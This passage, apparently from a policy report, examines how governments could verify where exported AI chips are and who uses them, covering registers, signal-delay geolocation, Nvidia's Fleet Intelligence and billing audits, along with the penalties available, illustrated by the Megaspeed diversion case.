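Some chips will be away for repair, so missing chips don't prove theft, and the operator needs a chance to produce the paperwork. The calculation works only if the list is complete, because nobody will ask to see a chip that isn't on it.

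### Registers and operator reports

*Near-Term Verification Methods* proposes that BIS set up a central register of serial numbers and owners, which could provide that list. BIS now has records of what exporters shipped, including the monthly reports on American-owned sites in five countries, but these are not inventories, and the general record-keeping rules do not require companies to keep inventories. The withdrawn standard for approved data centres would have required two inventory counts a year. Malaysia plans to make operators disclose the GPUs they import.

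A chip register costs the government little because companies do most of the work. It also makes other checks more useful. If a stolen chip turns up in Shanghai, officials can look up who last reported having it. If two sites report the same serial number, at least one report is wrong. But an entry shows only that somebody claims to have the chip.

Auditors can test a sample of entries by following each chip's invoices, customs filings, shipping documents and warehouse receipts from the factory to the data centre. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* rates this method as weak on its own, since companies can forge documents. The trail becomes harder to follow after the first sale. A few large distributors supply many small resellers around the world, and an American company is generally liable for a reseller's actions only if it knew the reseller meant to divert the chips.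 When Gigabyte traced the rack found in Shanghai, its records ended with the Malaysian customer.

### Power, cooling and satellite images

Electricity readings show whether a data centre is running. The power company already has them, so they cost little to obtain if the host government will share them. But they are too imprecise to reveal a small theft, and Malaysia's planned electricity disclosures have the same weakness.

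Power readings can reveal that a site is running far fewer chips than its operator reports. Cooling provides a second check, because the site has to remove the heat its machines produce. An operator could keep power use up by running other machines, but those would also cost money to buy and run.

Analysts can use satellite images without permission from the operator or the host. They can watch a building go up, see its substation and count the cooling units on the roof, then estimate how much equipment the site could support. Epoch AI tracks the largest data centres this way. These estimates measure capacity rather than installed equipment, since a half-empty hall looks much like a full one from above. Infrared images can show that a roof is warm, but not which company's chips are producing the heat.

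Images are most useful for finding large sites that nobody declared. They would not help find a few hundred stolen chips, which would fit in an ordinary office building.

### How signal delay bounds distance

A chip can also help prove where it is. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes a method in which a landmark, a trusted computer at a known place, sends the chip a challenge and measures how long the reply takes. Each advanced chip contains its own secret key and signs the reply with it so that another machine can't answer for it.

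Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, and the signal has to go both ways, so:

maximum distance = speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

For a round trip of 10 milliseconds:

200,000 × 0.010 ÷ 2 = 1,000 km

The chip is therefore within about 1,000 kilometres of the landmark. It is probably much closer, because cables rarely run straight and every device along the way adds delay. (Light in a vacuum is about half as fast again as light in fibre, so the limit that no signal could beat is 1,500 kilometres.)

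Suppose the landmark is in Singapore. Hong Kong is about 2,600 kilometres away, so a reply from there through fibre would take at least 26 milliseconds. A 10-millisecond reply is therefore good evidence that the chip is not in Hong Kong, but the chip could be in Singapore, Kuala Lumpur or Jakarta. The same result would be less reassuring for a landmark in Abu Dhabi, because much of Iran is within 1,000 kilometres. The Iranian mainland is a little over 200 kilometres from Abu Dhabi, so ruling it out would require a reply within about 2 milliseconds.

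A slow reply is weak evidence of where a chip is. If a chip in Abu Dhabi sits behind a congested network and takes 40 milliseconds to reply, the circle of possible locations grows to a radius of 4,000 kilometres and includes part of western China. Somebody then has to investigate or try again from another landmark, though the chip hasn't failed the test. With several landmarks, the chip must lie where all the circles overlap.

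Researchers can get closer than this by learning how delay relates to distance on real networks and estimating the likeliest position. *GeoFINDR* (2025), a study of how to locate rented cloud machines, compares several such methods:

| Method | Reported error |
|---|---|
| CBDG, an early reference method | Median 166 km; under 626 km in 90 per cent of cases |
| IGOD | Average 88.5 km |
| VLOC | 150 km at best |
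| GeoFINDR | Average 22.6 km |

The methods used different sets of landmarks, so their figures are only roughly comparable. The figures are also for virtual machines, which are software computers running on shared servers, and the errors might be larger or smaller for an AI chip that signs its own replies. A method with an average error of 23 kilometres could easily distinguish Malaysia from China, but it could not reliably distinguish Singapore from Johor, just across the strait, which could matter if a licence names a particular building.

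Location checks would be cheap. According to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, chipmakers would spend less than $1 million to develop the chip's internal software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year on landmarks. For a million chips, the landmarks would cost at most $12.50 per chip per year. Engineers have already made a simple version of the checks work on H100s.

The method can't track a chip during shipping, because a chip can reply only when it is installed and connected. A chip that stops replying may have been stolen, but it may also have failed or been switched off. Sophisticated opponents can also defeat the check in several ways, and the most serious weakness is the chip's secret key. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that anyone who extracted this key could make another chip pass for the original. Owners of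 older chips would have to install the software themselves, and those with the most to hide are the least likely to do so.

According to *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms*, chips near a border could use satellite links to determine their position more precisely. The owner would have to install antennas, and someone would have to pay for the satellite service. This might be worthwhile for a few large sites in the Gulf, but probably not for every university with a server.

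### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence service already does part of this. A small program on each server sends measurements to Nvidia's cloud. According to Nvidia, these include power, temperature, utilisation, memory errors and the state of the links between chips. The service is free, and the program's source code is public. The service also has each GPU sign a description of its internal software, which Nvidia compares with the expected version once a day or on request. Only the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations support this check, so it cannot confirm the identity of an H100.

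The company says little in that description about how it determines location. Exame's *Nvidia exige rastreamento de chips para novos parceiros no Sudeste Asiático* (2026) cites a December 2025 Reuters report that the software could estimate a chip's country from how long it took to communicate with Nvidia's servers.

Nvidia first offered the service as a voluntary tool for managing data centres. In early November 2026 Bloomberg reported that cloud companies in Southeast Asia had to enrol to become official Nvidia partners. At that point Nvidia did not automatically receive location data from every user, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. On 30 November Nvidia said it would require the software at all "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialise in renting out GPUs) outside the United States. These companies will be able to use it to verify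 the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits, according to Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony*.

The software then covered more than 100,000 GPUs. Even if all of them were GB300s, they would be only about 2 per cent of the roughly 20 million H100 equivalents that King estimates chipmakers have sold since 2022. The new requirement will raise that share, but as announced it does not apply to governments or companies that run chips for their own use. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* points out that Nvidia has not disclosed how it will enforce the requirement or what happens to a company that ignores it.

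Nvidia also visits customers to count chips, but a supplier's count is not enough, as the case of the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed shows. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said Nvidia had studied all of Megaspeed's deployments and "counted every one", according to Tom's Hardware. Epoch AI had earlier treated a gap between Megaspeed's imports and Nvidia's count as one of its two largest cases of alleged diversion. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Huang's statement could be true even if chips were diverted, since Nvidia may have counted every chip it was shown. A seller has an interest in the result, and its count can verify that no chips are missing only if someone compares it with an independent record of how many the customer bought.

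### The Chip Security Act

Congress may soon require some form of tracking. The Chip Security Act passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee 42–0 in March 2026, and by November the Senate had added it to its version of the annual defence bill, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Eastland reported on 4 December, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, that the last lawmaker whose approval it needed had agreed to include it in the final text. The Act was not yet law at that date because the defence bill still had to pass, but Congress has passed one every year for half a century.

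Accounts differ on how much the Act would require. According to a press release from the House committee on China, reproduced in Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*, the Commerce Department would have to introduce location verification, and chipmakers would have to report credible information about diversion. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* describes the version that passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee as a light-touch bill that accepts some existing business practices instead of forcing companies to add location tracking or remote shut-off.

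Eastland describes the December text as requiring either location tracking or inventory monitoring. Location tracking would produce a fresh measurement from the chip, while inventory monitoring might mean only that a company keeps a list. The Commerce Department would probably decide in its regulations how good the list has to be.

An industry group that includes Nvidia objected that chip tracking was untested and might not be feasible. This objection is weaker now that Nvidia requires its own customers to use such software. It still has some merit for older chips, and for any rule that relies on the software working against a determined government.

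### Customer and billing records

None of the methods described so far identifies the user of a rented chip, so an official needs the operator's customer records. A thorough know-your-customer check starts with a company's registration, owners, directors and intended use. The supplier compares these with US blacklists, often through a commercial service that searches company filings for hidden links. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* rates such checks as moderately effective. They depend on the quality of the service's data and describe the customer only on the day of the check. An auditor can later confirm that the supplier made the checks properly, but not that the customer told the truth.

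Billing records show what happened after the customer signed up. The operator knows how many chips it allocated to each customer and for how long, and can calculate the total work from:

operations = peak operations per second × utilisation × seconds × number of chips

Suppose a customer rents 1,000 H100s for 30 days and uses 40 per cent of their peak speed. Each chip can do about 989 trillion operations a second at 16 bits, and 30 days is 2.6 million seconds, so the total is about 10²⁴ operations. That is 1 per cent of the 10²⁶ threshold at which the AI Diffusion Rule would have controlled a model's weights. If the operator has to guess the utilisation, and it is really 30 or 50 per cent, the true total differs from the estimate by about a quarter but is still close to 1 per cent of the threshold.

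The Remote Access Rule limits how much computing power a customer can access, so the auditor has to know how many chips the customer had at any one time, but not how heavily it used them. The 1,000 H100s would total about 15.8 million TPP, which is over the 12 million threshold even if the customer left them idle.

Auditors can cross-check bills against allocation logs and electricity use, which makes it harder to invent a customer or leave one out. They would still see only some of a customer's compute use if the customer rents from several operators. *Near-Term Verification Methods* suggests that cloud companies share warning signs, as banks do to detect fraud. The paper proposes reports twice a year, which would come too late to stop a training run that lasts a month.

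These records are weakest at showing purpose. A bill for 1,000 chips shows the size of a job but not whether the resulting model will be used to sell shoes or to guide drones. An auditor can compare a customer's stated use with its line of business, and would have reason to question a small biology laboratory that suddenly rents thousands of chips. The paper rates this check as weak because a front company can claim any line of business.

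Private auditors could do most of the work, since BIS has too few people to check the records of every data centre. BIS has no system for accrediting them yet. It would also have to decide who pays them, because an auditor whom the operator hires and can replace has a reason to be lenient.

### Classifying workloads

Some researchers hope to use hardware measurements, such as power draw, memory use and traffic between chips, to classify what the chips are doing, for example as training or inference. The chips in a large training run work in step, so their traffic and power draw have a steady rhythm. Inference work rises and falls with user demand, with more in the daytime, and involves less traffic between distant chips.

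The distinction between training and inference is becoming less clear because developers now train many models by having them generate huge numbers of answers and rewarding the good ones, and much of that work is inference. Users could also try to disguise their jobs, so a classifier's high score on honest users' jobs would not show how well it identifies disguised ones.

Even an accurate classifier would produce many false alarms, because forbidden jobs are rare. Suppose, for illustration, that it catches 95 per cent of forbidden jobs and wrongly flags 5 per cent of permitted ones. Among 1,000 large jobs, 10 of them forbidden, it would flag nine or ten forbidden jobs and about 50 permitted ones, so about five of every six alarms would be false. That might be acceptable if an alarm only led to a question, but not if it cut off a hospital's access to computing.

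Classification would cost little where operators already collect the measurements, as Fleet Intelligence users do. But it is not among the ten methods in *Near-Term Verification Methods*, which covers those that governments could introduce within about a year. Classification also can't reveal intentions. For the hospital server that an army's contractor used at night, the best label a classifier could give is "image training". The data would show more, but it is what customers are least willing to reveal.

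### Privacy, secrets and trust

Operators and their customers have good reasons to dislike being monitored, but a location check need not reveal much. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), which proposes adding secure hardware to AI chips, notes that signal delay typically shows only which country a chip is in. A chip with that hardware could even calculate its own position and report only that it was in a permitted area. This answers the privacy objection to location checks fairly well, but billing records would still identify customers by name.

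Trade secrets are harder to protect. A competitor could learn from utilisation figures how efficiently a developer trains its models, and a customer list is valuable to any rival cloud company. An independent auditor could read the records and send BIS only the totals for customers above a threshold. Nvidia's software protects trade secrets less well because the measurements go to Nvidia, which may learn how heavily its customers use their chips just before it negotiates their next order. Nvidia says the software collects only data about the machines and their condition, and anyone can confirm this by reading the code, but the code does not show what Nvidia does with the data afterwards.

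Monitoring software can also introduce security flaws, and a flaw in a program installed on every server would give an intruder a way into all of them. NVIDIA responds that its program can only read data and cannot change the machine's settings, which reduces the risk but does not remove it. A central register would also be a target. After the strikes on Amazon's sites, a Gulf operator might reasonably hesitate to put the address of every chip in a foreign database. The register could show most users only the country and reserve exact addresses for inspectors, though sampling visits would then need an extra step.

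Partners may suspect that a tool for locating chips will later be used to shut them off. According to Exame, Nvidia says its GPUs have no remote shut-off and no built-in tracking device. But within a year, Fleet Intelligence went from a voluntary service to a condition of sale for many foreign customers, so a government whose hospitals and tax offices depend on these chips can reasonably ask what the next version will do. Public code helps because a partner can inspect each update before installing it. A written promise from the US government not to require a shut-off would help more, but the government would be giving up a power that some officials want.

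Combining methods limits the cost and intrusiveness of monitoring. Location checks can run continuously, with a video call if a chip stops responding and a site visit if the call doesn't resolve the problem. Customer records need a separate audit because location checks can't show who is logged in.

| Method | Are the chips there? | Are they running? | Who is using them? | For what? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
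| On-site inspection | Yes, on the day | Yes, if inspectors test them | Only from the operator's records | No |
| Video inspection | Probably | Partly | No | No |
| Random return requests | Yes, for the chips requested | No | No | No |
| Serial-number register and reports | Only as declared | No | Names the owner, not the renter | No |
| Power and cooling data | Very roughly | Yes, for the site as a whole | No | Perhaps a very large training run |
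| Satellite images | Only whether the site is large enough | Sometimes | No | No |
| Signal delay | Yes, usually to the country | Only that they are switched on | No | No |
| Fleet Intelligence | Yes, for enrolled chips | Yes | No | No |
| Customer checks | No | No | Yes, if the customer is honest | Only as declared |
| Billing and allocation records | Not on their own | Yes, for rented chips | The paying customer | Only the size of the job |
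| Workload classification | No | Yes | No | The type of work, not its purpose |

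## What a government can do when conditions are broken

An inspector who finds 2,000 chips missing from a site of 35,000 can't bring them back or switch off the other 33,000. The US government can still punish the buyer, but most penalties affect later shipments. The table lists the government's options roughly from mildest to most severe.

| Response | Effect on future supply | Effect on chips already delivered |
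|---|---|---|
| Questions and audits | None, unless the buyer refuses to answer | None, though an audit may show where they are |
| Fines | None directly | None |
| Withholding the next batch | Delays or stops one shipment | None |
| Letting an authorisation lapse | The buyer's suppliers need licences again | None |
| Revoking a licence | Stops whatever the seller has not yet shipped | Usually none |
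| Entity List | BIS normally refuses licences for the buyer | The buyer keeps them but may struggle to get parts and updates |
| Prosecution | Removes people who arrange shipments | Police can seize them if the host government agrees |
| Measures against the host country | Slows or stops shipments to many buyers | None directly |

The 2018 export control statute allows civil fines of up to twice the value of a transaction, so a company that diverted $50 million of servers could owe $100 million. A foreign company with no assets in the United States may never pay the fine, but BIS can then bar it from receiving American goods. The Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026) reports the Commerce Department's claim that its export penalties are 18 times higher than under the Biden administration.

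BIS can withhold a batch only if it approves chips in batches. It gave up that option for G42 in July 2026, when it let the company buy without licences. It could still take G42 off the approved list, but that would look far more hostile than a slow reply to an application. Letting an authorisation lapse takes the least political effort, because BIS doesn't have to act. G42's exemption will end that way in April 2027 unless BIS gives notice otherwise.

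A government can prosecute the people involved even when it can't recover the chips. By November 2026 the US government had charged 17 people in six chip-smuggling investigations. In one case, Korea JoongAng Daily's *Nvidia hardware worth $800 million reached a firm* reports that three people tied to the server maker Super Micro allegedly diverted $510 million of servers to China. Taiwan charged nine people in August 2026, including an Nvidia employee, over 74 servers worth nearly $40 million.

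One American rule applies to chips even after delivery. The export regulations forbid anyone to use, service, sell or move an item if they know somebody has violated them in connection with it. An American technician who knew a rack was smuggled could not lawfully repair it. The rule has little effect on a laboratory in China that needs no American help.

### The Entity List

The Entity List names companies and other organisations that need a licence to receive some or all goods under US export rules. A committee from the Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and Treasury departments most recently decided to add seven firms in Southeast Asia, according to The Straits Times' *Three Malaysia-based entities among seven in S-E Asia on US trade blacklist*. BIS filed the listing on 23 November 2026. The seven firms now need licences for every item subject to the export regulations, and BIS will presume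 denial. The requirement also covers transfers within a country, so the firms can't avoid it by buying servers from a local company. Goods already in transit had 30 days to arrive.

BIS can list a company without proving a violation. It listed these seven firms because of a "significant risk" that they were or would become involved in diversion, according to Eastland and Diaz in *US blacklists Megaspeed, firm at centre of Nvidia chip-smuggling probe*. One of the seven is a Singapore unit of the Chinese company Alibaba, which denies ever diverting restricted chips.

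Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, questioned whether the listing would stop AI chips. Factories in Taiwan make most of Nvidia's chips, and BIS had left out a footnote that it often adds to extend a listing to foreign-made goods produced with US technology. BIS replied that its existing rules cover advanced chips made anywhere. That appears to be right, because the Remote Access Rule kept the direct-product rule for those chips worldwide. But Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* suggests that the missing footnote may leave a gap for less powerful chips.

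BIS has put companies in friendly countries on its trade blacklist before. In March 2025 it added 80 organisations, including some in the UAE and Taiwan, according to Tom's Hardware's *US expands China trade blacklist, closes subsidiary loopholes*. One was the Taiwanese arm of Inspur, a Chinese server maker already on the list. Listing a Chinese company's subsidiary is much easier politically than listing a partner's national champion.

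### The Megaspeed case

Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, is the best-documented example of how slowly these responses can follow one another. Epoch AI counted its imports among the largest alleged cases of diversion. NDTV's *Months Before Nvidia Row, US Urged Indonesia To Raid Megaspeed Unit* (2026) reports that the company denies wrongdoing and that there has been no public finding that it broke the rules.

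| Date | Event | Months after the September 2024 visit |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Megaspeed separates from a Chinese gaming company and reportedly starts buying Nvidia chips | – |
| 2024 | The Commerce Department opens an inquiry; a BIS official visits a Megaspeed site in Malaysia in September | 0 |
| May 2025 | The department asks Nvidia for its records of sales to Megaspeed | 8 |
| June 2025 | BIS and Singapore's police question Megaspeed's chief executive; Nvidia stops sales | 9 |
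| October 2025 to February 2026 | More than $800 million of Nvidia hardware reportedly reaches Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary | 13–17 |
| November 2026 | BIS puts Megaspeed on the Entity List | 26 |

The delays may be up to eight months longer than the table shows, because the Commerce Department has not said in which month of 2024 it opened the inquiry.

The exact date Nvidia accepted Megaspeed as a customer is not public either. Shilov, in *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI*, writes that Megaspeed began buying large quantities of chips after it emerged in 2023. Its assets grew about ninetyfold in a year, from $33 million in 2023 to $3 billion in 2024, according to Khaleej Times' *What is Megaspeed?* (2026). Growth that fast in a little-known company deserves a closer look from any supplier.

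The BIS official who visited in September 2024 found Nvidia hardware still in its boxes, according to an Arabic summary of New York Times reporting, *لغز Megaspeed هل وجدت الصين طريقاً سرياً إلى رقائق إنفيديا*. American officials feared that Megaspeed would ship it elsewhere after the inspection. They also suspected, without conclusive evidence, that some chips had already gone to China. They shared their concerns with Nvidia and the governments of Singapore and Malaysia.

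Nvidia therefore had a warning about nine months before it stopped sales. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, later told the Senate that it decided to stop after visiting a Megaspeed data centre where some employees had not wanted Nvidia's staff to examine the systems, according to CBS News' *5 key takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony today*.

Nvidia's block on Megaspeed did not work. Trade records show that Megaspeed's Malaysian sister company bought at least $4.8 billion of equipment between June 2024 and February 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia business partner Megaspeed denies ‘illegal transfer of AI chips’ to China*. If the two sets of records are comparable, about a sixth of it arrived after the block. Nvidia has not explained these later shipments. Megaspeed may have been able to buy from server makers, which would not have known about the block because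 Nvidia did not disclose it until November 2026. In October 2025 an Nvidia spokesman was still defending Megaspeed in public, according to Znews' *Người phụ nữ bí ẩn đang gây rắc rối cho Nvidia*.

An Entity List entry in June 2025 would have been public and would have bound every seller. Without one, the hardware kept arriving for eight months after Nvidia stopped its sales, and BIS waited another nine months before acting.

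BIS may have had good reason to wait at first, because a public step can alert a suspect, but Megaspeed knew about the inquiry once BIS had questioned its chief executive. Politics probably explains more of the delay. President Trump said his Commerce Secretary was being careful not to upset China. The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026) reports that BIS had added no one to the list since October 2025 and had held off listing more than 100 companies flagged as security risks. Stanciuc's *US blacklists Megaspeed* (2026) reports that four other departments had wanted for months to list Megaspeed. BIS listed it after two weeks of criticism from senators and the Treasury Secretary.

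It is still uncertain whether Megaspeed diverted chips. Indonesian police searched its local subsidiary in early 2026 at the FBI's request and found server racks that had apparently never been unpacked, but no GPUs. An unnamed Indonesian official alleged that much of Megaspeed's hardware had gone on to China, according to The Straits Times' *Indonesian police find empty server racks during raid on Megaspeed subsidiary* (2026). Import records show that H100s went to the subsidiary, but their absence from one site does not establish where they went. Malaysia's prime minister said there was no evidence that Megaspeed's hardware had left his country, and Huang testified that he did not believe the company had diverted chips. Megaspeed says inspections by BIS, Malaysia's trade ministry and Nvidia found no violations. In November 2026 it hired an American law firm to count its GPUs, according to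 Tom's Hardware.

Senator Pete Ricketts proposed a bill that would have given the Commerce Department 30 days to decide whether to list Megaspeed, with temporary restrictions in the meantime. Under a general rule of that kind, an honest company could lose a month of deliveries because of a false tip. But a month's delay would do much less harm than a wrongful listing, and BIS could lift the restrictions if it found nothing.

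### What leverage survives delivery

The smuggling cases show that some people risked losing access to parts and repairs for Nvidia's systems. Huang told members of Congress in May 2025 that nobody would take that risk, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia ignored warning signs as Chinese chip smuggling fears rose*.

Withholding replacement chips gives a supplier little leverage, because few chips fail. The study of 1,056 GPUs found a failure rate of 0.45 per cent a year. At that rate, an owner of 35,000 would lose about 630 in four years, or 1.8 per cent. Even if chips failed ten times as often, more than four-fifths would still be working. Withholding other parts gives more leverage, since one broken network switch or cooling pump can idle a whole rack. An owner can reduce that leverage by storing spares or stripping some machines to repair others.

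Software gives the supplier somewhat more leverage. Without updates, a data centre gradually becomes less secure and may be unable to run the newest programs. But anyone can download Nvidia's standard drivers and programming tools, so a company that lost its support contract could probably still get many updates. It would lose the help of engineers who diagnose faults in large clusters, which would matter most if its own staff were inexperienced.

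For many Gulf companies, losing American customers and partners would be worse than losing spare parts. If BIS put Humain on the Entity List, the American client that has reserved most of Humain's next Nvidia systems would probably leave, and banks might be reluctant to lend against the remaining contracts. This leverage is greatest over companies that serve the American market. A government data centre that runs an open model for the country's own ministries would have much less to lose.

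### A worked example: yearly batches

Withholding a shipment of chips has less effect once the partner has built up a stock. Suppose a partner receives 100,000 chips at the start of every year and retires each batch after four years. If the United States withholds the second batch, the partner has 100,000 chips instead of the planned 200,000, a loss of half. If it withholds the fifth batch instead, the partner has 300,000 chips instead of 400,000, a loss of a quarter.

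The effect grows if the United States keeps refusing. Newer chips are also faster, so the partner loses computing power more quickly than it loses chips. If performance doubles every 1.9 years, as CSIS assumed, each batch is about 1.44 times as powerful as the one before. Taking the first batch as 1, the second, third and fourth provide 1.44, 2.07 and 2.99, and the missing fifth would have provided 4.30. The share of planned computing power that remains in year 5 is therefore:

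(1.44 + 2.07 + 2.99) ÷ (1.44 + 2.07 + 2.99 + 4.30) ≈ 60 per cent

| Start of year | Chips left | Share of planned chips | Share of planned computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 300,000 | 75% | 60% |
| 6 | 200,000 | 50% | 33% |
| 7 | 100,000 | 25% | 13% |
| 8 | None | 0% | 0% |

In practice the decline would be slower, because a partner that couldn't replace its chips would run them for more than four years. It would also have time to find another supplier or settle the dispute.

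A government keeps the most leverage when chips ship in small, regular batches. A partner that received all 400,000 chips in the first year would lose nothing from a cut-off until those chips aged. A slow response also reduces leverage, because more chips arrive before the cut-off. If BIS took 26 months to respond to a suspicion, as it did with Megaspeed, the partner would receive at least two more batches in the meantime.

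### Would Washington punish a close partner?

A threat to cut off the UAE completely would be hard to believe. A cutoff would hurt American cloud companies with data centres there, AI developers that rely on Emirati money, and military cooperation. Officials would have to accept that damage over a breach that might involve a few thousand chips. Partners also have reason to doubt such a threat because US officials have kept approving arms sales to countries while investigating suspected violations there.

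The 26-month delay over Megaspeed also suggests caution, but it is weaker evidence than it looks because the administration apparently worried about China's reaction to the listing, not Singapore's. A dispute with G42 would raise different concerns, and nobody knows how BIS would weigh them.

Partners also have something to lose. The UAE could not quickly replace American chips with Chinese ones, but a partner's threat to switch suppliers becomes more believable over several years, especially if the partner already has a large stock of chips to use while it waits. Investment ties give the United States leverage too, because Emirati funds would not want a dispute that reduced the value of their American holdings.

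Smaller penalties are more credible, and the United States has already delayed chips for partners. The Commerce Department reportedly approved G42's first purchase only after pressing the UAE on its investment promises. The licence requirement for five countries covers even Thailand, a US treaty ally, and Singapore, which hosts American warships. It reportedly led Nvidia to pause server shipments to four of the five. Because the requirement exempts American-owned buyers, BIS can put pressure on these governments with less harm to American companies.

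The United States is not known to have cut off a partner government's AI chips as punishment for a breach. The closest precedent is from arms sales. In 2019 the United States removed Turkey, a NATO member, from the F-35 fighter programme for taking delivery of a Russian air-defence system. Turkey kept the system despite this severe penalty.
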